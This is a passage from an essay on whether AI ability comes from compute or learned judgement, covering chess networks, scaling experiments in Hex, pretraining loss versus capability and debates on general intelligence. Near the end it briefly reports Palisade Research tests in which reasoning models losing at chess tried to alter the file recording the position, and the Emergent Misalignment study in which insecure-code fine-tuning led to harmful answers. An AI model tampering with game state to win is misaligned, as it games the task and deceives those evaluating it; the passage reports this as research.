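Making a network better at puzzles doesn't necessarily make it a better player. Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further by having it play against itself without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points. Puzzles are designed to have a winning move, but a player in a real game must also recognise when there isn't one.

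### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

People can apparently learn some of this judgement. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the lines it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that a weaker network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, saw which moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. If they learned the concepts, a person can use part of AlphaZero's judgement with far less computing power than it took to discover it. But four players is a very small sample, and because there was no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The study also didn't test whether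 the grandmasters went on to win more games.

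## Trading training compute against thinking time

Chessformer and AlphaZero's network both got their judgement from enormous amounts of earlier search, so one could argue that a learned heuristic is just stored computation. On this view, the system that looks smarter has only done more of its computing in advance, and better judgement isn't a separate source of ability.

The best-known expression of this attitude is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in 2019. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the end, by a wide margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he wrote, researchers tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but the breakthroughs came from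 search or learning on a much larger scale.

Chess partly supports Sutton's argument. Stockfish's developers deleted evaluation rules that people had refined for years, because a learned network did better. But Sutton presented Kasparov's defeat as a victory for massive search, while Hsu writes that Deep Blue's team passed up extra speed to work on chess knowledge. Sutton's essay is also about where good judgement comes from in the long run, rather than whether it matters. His argument depends on there being learning methods that turn compute into good judgement, and such methods are better than ones that waste compute.

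### When a training cost pays for itself

Amortisation means spreading a one-off cost over many later uses. Suppose training costs F and lowers the compute needed for each answer from a to b. Then n answers cost F + bn with the training and an without it. The totals are equal when

n = F / (a − b)

If training takes a million units of compute and cuts each answer from 100 units to 10, it saves as much compute as it used after 1,000,000/90, or about 11,100 answers. After a million answers, the trained system has used 11 million units, including training, and the untrained one has used 100 million.

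A network can need a great deal of use before it saves any compute overall. Stockfish searched about 530 million positions to produce the training data for DeepMind's chess transformer. Even if training and running the network had taken no compute, it would have had to replace the same search in another 530 million positions just to break even. If a player makes 40 moves per game, that is about 13 million games.

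Run-time compute can't be spread across many answers the way training compute can, because each answer needs its own. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most recent AI progress probably didn't come from models thinking longer. Models use more compute per task partly because they now complete larger tasks. If they were improving mainly by thinking longer, they would eventually cost too much to be useful.

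### Jones's experiments with Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much run-time compute a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, a game with simple rules that can be played on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games. The best played about as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

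He then took snapshots trained on the largest board and varied their search from one position per move to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the run-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search reached the minimum of one position.

Increasing training compute tenfold cuts the compute needed per move fifteenfold, but training uses far more compute than a single move. Suppose training compute rises from 10^16 operations to 10^17, and the compute for each move falls from 1.5 billion operations to 100 million. The extra training takes 9 × 10^16 operations and each move takes 1.4 billion fewer, so total compute is lower only after about 64 million moves. Someone who wants to play only one game would use less compute by searching more on each move.

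The exchange rate also implies a best way to divide compute between training and play. If T is training compute and R is run-time compute per move, Jones's figure means that R is proportional to T^(−1.18). The total for n moves, T + nR, is lowest when T is 1.18 times nR. A program should therefore use about 54 per cent of its compute in training and 46 per cent in play, however many moves it makes, as long as the same exchange rate holds.

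Jones expected run-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. He suggested that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up, most of which don't occur in any single game.

Other results in the paper also fit the view that judgement is stored computation. Strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, with no jump that might indicate a sudden insight. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Jones pointed out that the same happens in a trivial game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A stronger Hex program may simply have sampled more strategies, although Jones thought the resemblance might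 be a coincidence.

The rate of improvement varies between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to Connect Four and Pentago, a game about getting five in a row. The paper gives an exponent of about 1.3 for the relationship between training compute and the odds of winning in Hex, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago were significantly smaller. There is no reason to expect that ten times the training compute will replace fifteen times the thinking time elsewhere.

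### Thinking time in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives training compute as roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. After training, a model can use more compute on a question by making several attempts, reasoning for longer, searching through partial solutions or checking its work.

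Each model has its own curve of score against spending, so a comparison of two models depends on which points on the curves are compared. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes two options. One is to compare scores at a high level of spending, ideally where the curves have flattened, though some may never flatten. The other is to fix a score and compare the lowest spending at which each model reaches it. This is close to the compute equivalent, and it gives no finite number if a model never reaches the score.

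*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, plots models' benchmark scores against the number of tokens they used. Returns diminished as models used more tokens, and some models scored much higher than others with the same number. Newer models tended to score higher and could also use more tokens. MIRI argues that training compute still limits what a model can do overall, even though extra thinking sometimes gives a larger gain for less compute.

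UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found something similar on cybersecurity tasks, where the harder ones may need tens of millions of tokens per attempt. Some models used a large token budget better than others, even when they ran inside the same type of supporting software. The institute cautions that this may not hold outside cybersecurity. Still, the finding suggests that extra thinking time helps some models more than others, so a single exchange rate between training compute and thinking time would be misleading for language models.

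Removing thinking time shows how much a model can do by immediate judgement. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output limits to stop them from writing any reasoning before they answer. GPT-5.5 had about an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people roughly three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at this success rate has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's estimates for models that may write out their reasoning grew at a similar rate until GPT-4 and about twice as fast afterwards. Immediate judgement has therefore kept improving, but more slowly than models' use of thinking time.

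### Equal loss, unequal ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models and proposed that AI companies use loss and other measurements to set common limits on development. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), pointing out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

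He compares individual models with nearly the same loss, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The figures below come from two accounts of his article, Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
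| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists three leading models from late 2025 at 152 to 154 on the public version of the index. If the two versions are roughly comparable, o3 was much closer to those models than to GPT-4o.

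GPT-4.5 is the opposite case. Its loss was about 0.026 lower than o3's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025, so the gap between the two models equals more than a year's fall in loss. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan concluded that a given loss tends to set a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum.

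Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that o3 achieved more with the same compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute that pretraining loss doesn't reflect, and both o1 and o3 reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o does not. Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet are a fairer comparison because neither had an extended thinking mode, but the gain between them was only three points. Claude 3.7, which had such a mode, gained seven more.

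The timing of progress at the two companies also points to reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. He suggested that Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Others credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with development, and the dates alone can't settle which explanation is right.

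In 2026 the mismatch between loss and scores reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index sped up at the same time. On 5 December the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output. The tests behind both indexes let models vary how much they write, so better use of output can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its research reports.

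The two abilities could produce the same score. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If reinforcement learning teaches it to notice and correct half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 61 per cent. Better pretraining that halved the number of mistakes would raise the success rate by the same amount, but unlike the reinforcement learning, it would also lower the pretraining loss.

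### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to reach. The best-known case for the second view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by Yang Yue and colleagues (2025). The paper compares how well pretrained models solve problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right.

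The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the original models already had a fairly high probability of producing. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of solutions it finds. Training a model on reasoning written by a stronger one could add new kinds of solution.

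Several groups disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem despite faulty reasoning, which favours whichever model makes more varied guesses. When they counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on recent competition problems even with many attempts.

Another objection was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including logic puzzles. Their model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

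Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model a set of simple operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning to apply them one after another. The model could then handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones. Training it to imitate correct answers did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model a general skill of combining operations it already knew.

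These results may be compatible. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It then completes the whole task once in ten billion tries, too rarely for any experimenter to observe. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90 per cent per step, the model succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. The untrained model arguably had the ability already, but too unreliably for it to be useful. Yue and colleagues' description fits better on easier problems, where the untrained model succeeds once in a hundred tries.

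People who train models also emphasise different effects of reinforcement learning. Dwarkesh Patel discussed it with three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to a Chinese summary, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that an intermediate stage of training on synthetic reasoning takes a model 80 per cent of the way, and that reinforcement learning then refines its strategy. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that reinforcement learning also reduces variety, so that models reuse the same themes and names in stories. This fits the finding that models without this training gain more from many attempts.

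Charlie O'Neill, who works on model training at Baseten, said that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. By the formula for repeated attempts, the earlier version would need about 460 tries for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and something would have to recognise which try was right. If each try uses the same amount of compute, the training cuts the run-time compute needed for that task by a factor of about 460. This is a large gain in quality at run time, even if the model could already solve the task occasionally.

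### When total compute is equal

The stored-computation argument explains how a chess network can play well without explicit search, and why comparing systems only by run-time compute makes those that used a lot of compute in training look more efficient than they are. It probably also explains some of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But it would show that quality is nothing more than compute only if systems that used the same total compute always performed equally well.

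In Jones's experiments, each network improved with training and then levelled off, some at a higher level than others. At any given amount of training compute, some networks were well below the best. They had all learned by the same method, so the difference came mostly from the choice of network. Similarly, in the chess experiment by Monroe and colleagues, a better way of representing the board was equivalent to 1.6 times as much computation, although the networks learned from the same data.

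A defender of the argument could reply that discovering the better design also took compute, including the experiments, the researchers' brains and the evolution that produced them. But by that count, two research teams with the same background and the same computers have used the same amount of compute. If one of them finds a better method, the difference must come from luck or from better judgement about what to try.

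It also matters whether the earlier computation produced stored answers or a general method. An endgame database stores answers, so it helps only in the positions it contains. Alpha-beta search is a method that can be written in a few lines, and with good move ordering it roughly halves the exponent in every search. As searches get deeper, the work it saves eventually exceeds any fixed amount that went into discovering it.

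Learned judgement lies somewhere between the two. DeepMind's chess transformer solved puzzles it had not been trained on, but a smaller version lost about 500 Elo points when the pieces on the back row were shuffled. In the amortisation formula, n includes only the uses in which training helps. A system whose judgement worked on tasks outside its training could spread the same training compute over many more uses.

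## Whether learned judgement carries over to tasks nobody designed for

Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess but couldn't play draughts, because its makers had built every part of it for chess. An AI that can do many things could be a large collection of parts that are each built for one task, with another part that chooses between them. Or it could be a single system that learns judgement it can use for many tasks, including ones its makers never considered.

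Better judgement is more useful if it carries over between tasks. If ability comes in separate parts, a better chess evaluation improves only chess, and an AI would need thousands of separate improvements to surpass people at everything. If many tasks rely on the same learned judgement, improving it helps with all of them at once.

### The debate before language models

In an early chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007, Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a system of "interdependent internally specialized processes" on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He thought AI researchers had gone wrong by looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, as a physicist might.

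In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world, an exchange known as the AI-Foom debate. Hanson thought design mattered less than the large stock of facts, tools and small methods that a mind accumulates, which he argued accounts for most of its ability. He praised Cyc, whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984, for taking this seriously. Because such content takes a long time to gather and teams can trade it, he didn't expect a single insight to give anyone a huge lead. Yudkowsky replied that a good enough design would gather its own content.

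Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, since a fairly simple design had succeeded without learning from human games. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, while their dispute was about systems that are good at many tasks.

Language models fit neither position neatly. Their design is simple and has no parts built for particular subjects, which counts against *Levels*. But they need trillions of words of human writing, about as much accumulated content as anyone could supply. Hanson seems to have been right that a system would need a great deal of content, and Yudkowsky that it could absorb that content without people entering it fact by fact.

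### One predictor behind many abilities

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness a single store of intelligence, that of one predictor trained on a very large body of data, although from a distance they can look like a set of techniques for particular abilities. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because predicting and compressing are equivalent.

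If a model assigns probability p to the next piece of a text, a standard method called arithmetic coding can store that piece in about −log₂ p bits, which is the model's loss on it. Anyone with the same model can then recover the text exactly. The length of the compressed file is therefore about equal to the model's total loss over the text.

Learning to predict text could lead to general ability because text depends on what its writers knew. A model can better predict the last line of a proof if it follows the argument, and the next move in a chess game if it knows where the pieces are. Training a model to predict all kinds of text should therefore favour any knowledge that helps it predict some of them.

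*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that compress text better also do better at tasks. It measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation was −0.93 across all subjects and −0.95 in mathematics, negative because fewer bits mean better compression. Models of different sizes from different companies lay close to one straight line.

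Compressing one kind of text well doesn't by itself make a model good at anything else, though. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a network with only 163 million parameters that reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million, counting the decoder and the trained weights. Only one other program on a long-running compression benchmark had done better, but nobody would expect this network to prove theorems. The straight line that Huang and colleagues found probably depends on all their models having learned from a very wide range of text.

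It is also hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss of GPT-4 as about 0.91, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token was about 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the other model. That difference gives no indication that the second model would be able to do groundbreaking mathematics. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

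Models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 do. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who quotes Yudkowsky's remark, adds the example of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two models are almost three years apart, and he credits nearly all the progress between them to later training and reasoning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this for models that anyone can download. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, and predicts each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement (between 35 and 75 per cent) didn't require a pretrained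 model that was better at predicting text.

Pachocki could accept this and say that developers have become better at using the predictor. That would save his claim but make it harder to test. After pretraining, developers might be adding a general skill, such as checking one's own work, or thousands of lessons for separate kinds of task.

### Learning chess from text

Chess is a good test because language models have no board, rules or search built into them. In early 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen and the programmer Shawn Presser trained GPT-2 on chess games written out as text. It played plausible openings and then blundered.

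By September 2023, users had noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text, played chess rather well when they gave it the moves so far. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against chess programs and estimated its rating at about 1,750, the level of a decent club player. It tried an illegal move in about 16 per cent of games.

OpenAI may have prepared the model for chess, however. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1,800 or higher. If OpenAI did the same for the earlier model, someone had chosen good games for it to imitate, and its rating was close to that of the weakest players in the collection.

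Adam Karvonen trained small networks of this kind to predict the next character in millions of game records from Lichess (*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, 2024). He then fitted a simple formula to read the contents of each square from a network's internal numbers, and it was right for about 99 per cent of squares. The network therefore encoded the positions of the pieces, although its only input was the list of moves.

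A network might contain such information without using it, so Karvonen also edited the internal board. When he deleted a piece from it, the network mostly chose moves that were legal on the edited board.

The network also estimated how strong the players were, since that helps to predict their moves. The larger network won about 70 per cent of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, but only about 17 per cent when the game began with 20 random moves. Random moves look like bad play, and a game that has been played badly is most likely to continue that way, so the network predicted weak moves. Karvonen found the direction in the network's internal numbers that distinguished strong players from weak ones. Shifting those numbers towards strong play raised the win rate in these games by a factor of up to 2.6, so the network still had some skill that it didn't use when it was only predicting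 moves.

A predictor can also do better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it nearly always played the move it gave the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1,500, because the players had made different mistakes that cancelled out. The effect disappeared when the training games came from players rated up to 1,500.

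So these networks do have a chess part, which training produced and which is of little use for anything else. This makes the two pictures harder to tell apart, because a general learning method can fill a network with specialised parts. Finding a representation of the board inside a model shows that such a part can form without anyone designing it, but isn't evidence that chess and other tasks have anything in common.

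A general model is an inefficient choice for chess alone. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament of general models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed its rating at about 1,200. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 2,400 points lower would score about one point in a million games, though human and computer ratings aren't really on the same scale. DeepMind's chess transformer reached a rating of 2,299 against programs with only 270 million parameters, far fewer than a leading general model has.

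General models have improved a great deal since then, and those that can use a computer can also run a chess program such as Stockfish. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, some reasoning models that were losing to a chess program tried to change the file that recorded the position.

### One factor across benchmarks

If many tasks draw on a shared store, a model that is good at one task should tend to be good at the rest. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, and researchers have borrowed their statistics for models. In the simplest version, the score of model i on benchmark j is

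x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

where g_i is the model's general ability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e_ij is everything else. If all the scores are on a standard scale and two benchmarks have λ values of 0.9 and 0.8, the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores across 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation among roughly a hundred models. But in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors, which they labelled reasoning,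 comprehension and core language modelling, to explain the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks.

We can't infer much from this about what is inside a model. Suppose every AI company sold a box containing two unrelated programs, one for translation and one for chess, and richer companies wrote better versions of both. Scores for translation and chess would be closely correlated, even though the programs had nothing in common. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between his factor and model size, so size could account for about a quarter of the variation in the factor (0.49² is 0.24). Differences in the amount of training data could account for more. Many models on such leaderboards are also adapted from the same few pretrained models, so they would resemble one another anyway.

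In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a deeper problem, which is that a general ability would make test scores correlate strongly, but so would a large set of independent skills if each test used many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills and no general ability, and each test uses a random 600 of the skills. Two tests will share about 360 skills, so the correlation between them will be about 360/600, or 0.6. An analyst will then find a strong general factor even though there is no general ability.

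### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments that change the training can separate these explanations better. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere (2024) pretrained models with and without computer code in the data. The model trained on the best mixture with code did up to 8.2 per cent better at reasoning in ordinary language than a model trained only on text. The gain on these tasks, which contain no code, was real but modest, while performance on code improved twelvefold.

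Whether training a model on mathematics also improves its other abilities depends on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that most of those that had become better at mathematics improved little at other tasks. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its results in other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made it lose abilities it already had.

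The most surprising transfer comes from games. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by having it play a simple three-card form of poker against itself. Its scores in mathematics and general reasoning each rose by more than 8 per cent, although this training included no mathematics. In *Play to Generalize*, Yunfei Xie and colleagues (2025) found that practising simple arcade games such as Snake made an image-reading model better at answering mathematical questions about pictures.

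Both results warrant caution because both experiments relied mainly on Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) showed that rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points for rewarding correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. So a Qwen model may need only a nudge to use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining, and poker may have provided that nudge. Something would still have carried over, but it would be the habit of working carefully more than anything about poker.

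Narrow training can also have unwelcome effects on other tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. If the model were a collection of separate parts, this training should have changed only the coding part. The result is perhaps the clearest sign among the experiments here that different tasks draw on something in common, although a disposition spread rather than a skill.

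### The 722 manuscripts

Open mathematical problems test whether learned judgement carries over, because no training data could have contained their answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

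Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. A result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which they very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. When OpenAI released the papers, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

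The results cover most areas of mathematics. One shows that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, can't lie in the outer quarter of the strip already known to contain them. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly looking for cases that break a rule.

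The modular picture has trouble explaining this, because nobody builds a part for one open problem, and three hours is far too short to build one for each. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, along with a new sieve (a tool for counting primes). Making two methods compatible requires knowing both, which is easier with a shared store of knowledge than with separate ones. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in the papers once they understand them.

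It is harder to say how far the model's judgement had to carry over beyond its training, because OpenAI has published very little about that training. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* identifies the model only as an internal frontier model and links to the company's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that their solutions can break down in finite time.

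OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that training of the model began on 28 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's later account that a "step change" in performance and rumours heard on 1 September prompted the company to try the model on famous open problems. Its agents had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours of work. Eight days is a very short time to pretrain a leading model and solve a famous problem with it, so the run that began in August was probably a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, on an existing model.

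OpenAI hasn't said what that stage contained or how much of it was mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with OpenAI's coding tool, asked the company whether it had trained the model on his sessions. Willison reports that he got no answer. OpenAI has released the prompts for only ten of the 372 results.

Mathematics is a poor example of a task nobody designed for, because AI companies have trained models on it for years. Its answers are easy to check, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. The manuscripts are strong evidence that judgement carries over from known to unknown mathematics and between its branches, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to medicine or diplomacy. OpenAI added a result in quantum field theory on 26 October, but that field is also close to mathematics.

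### No free lunch

Some critics think a general problem-solver is impossible in principle, and they appeal to theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These "no free lunch" theorems say that for any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f runs over every possible problem of a given size, m is the number of different candidates the method has tried, and d is the list of results it got. This means that every method does equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had proved similar theorems for learning the year before.

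Suppose a quiz has three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible answer keys. You learn that the first two answers are both yes, which leaves two keys, one with yes for the third question and one with no. Guessing that the pattern continues is right for one key and guessing that it breaks is right for the other, so the two rules are equally good on average. The same would be true with a thousand questions and 999 known answers.

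The theorems are correct, but they give every answer key equal weight, and almost all possible keys have no pattern. We can show how rare patterns are by counting the files that a program could compress. There are far fewer short files than long ones, so any compression program can shorten fewer than one file in a thousand by more than ten bits. He's program shortened Wikipedia by about 7.2 billion bits. It could shorten fewer than 1 in 2^(7 billion) files of the same original size by that much, so real text is nothing like a typical member of the set that the theorems average over.

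Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2023) made a similar reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. They found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even before training, and that a network designed for images could also learn from tables of data unrelated to images. A bias towards simplicity seems to suit many real problems.

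This answers the claim of impossibility but establishes little more. Two problems can both have plenty of structure and share very little of it. Knowing English grammar, for example, hardly helps with predicting the weather. The theorems don't establish how much structure real problems share, and we can find that out only through experiments like the ones above.

### Kelly's and Chollet's objections

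Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is many kinds of thinking, not one quantity that a machine could have more of. He points out that some animals beat us at a few of these kinds. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. He also thinks engineering always involves trade-offs, so no machine could be the best at everything.

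Training a model for one task can make it worse at another. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer only on puzzles, it improved at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in ordinary play. But such trade-offs hold for a fixed amount of resources, and a larger or better-trained model can improve at both tasks at once. A general AI also wouldn't have to beat every specialised machine to surpass people. For example, it could play chess better than Carlsen even if it lost every game to Stockfish.

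Kelly's point about many kinds of thinking fits the unevenness of current models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an* that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that many models are still poor at basic office tasks. These are different models, so the comparison is a little unfair, but people who can do research mathematics can usually also manage a spreadsheet. If a model's skill came entirely from one general ability, we would expect smaller gaps. The gaps make more sense if much of that skill comes from training on particular kinds of task, some of which are far easier to train on than others.

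In the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that all intelligence, including ours, is specialised for some set of problems. Yudkowsky answered the same year that the problems in our universe are a tiny and very orderly part of all possible problems.

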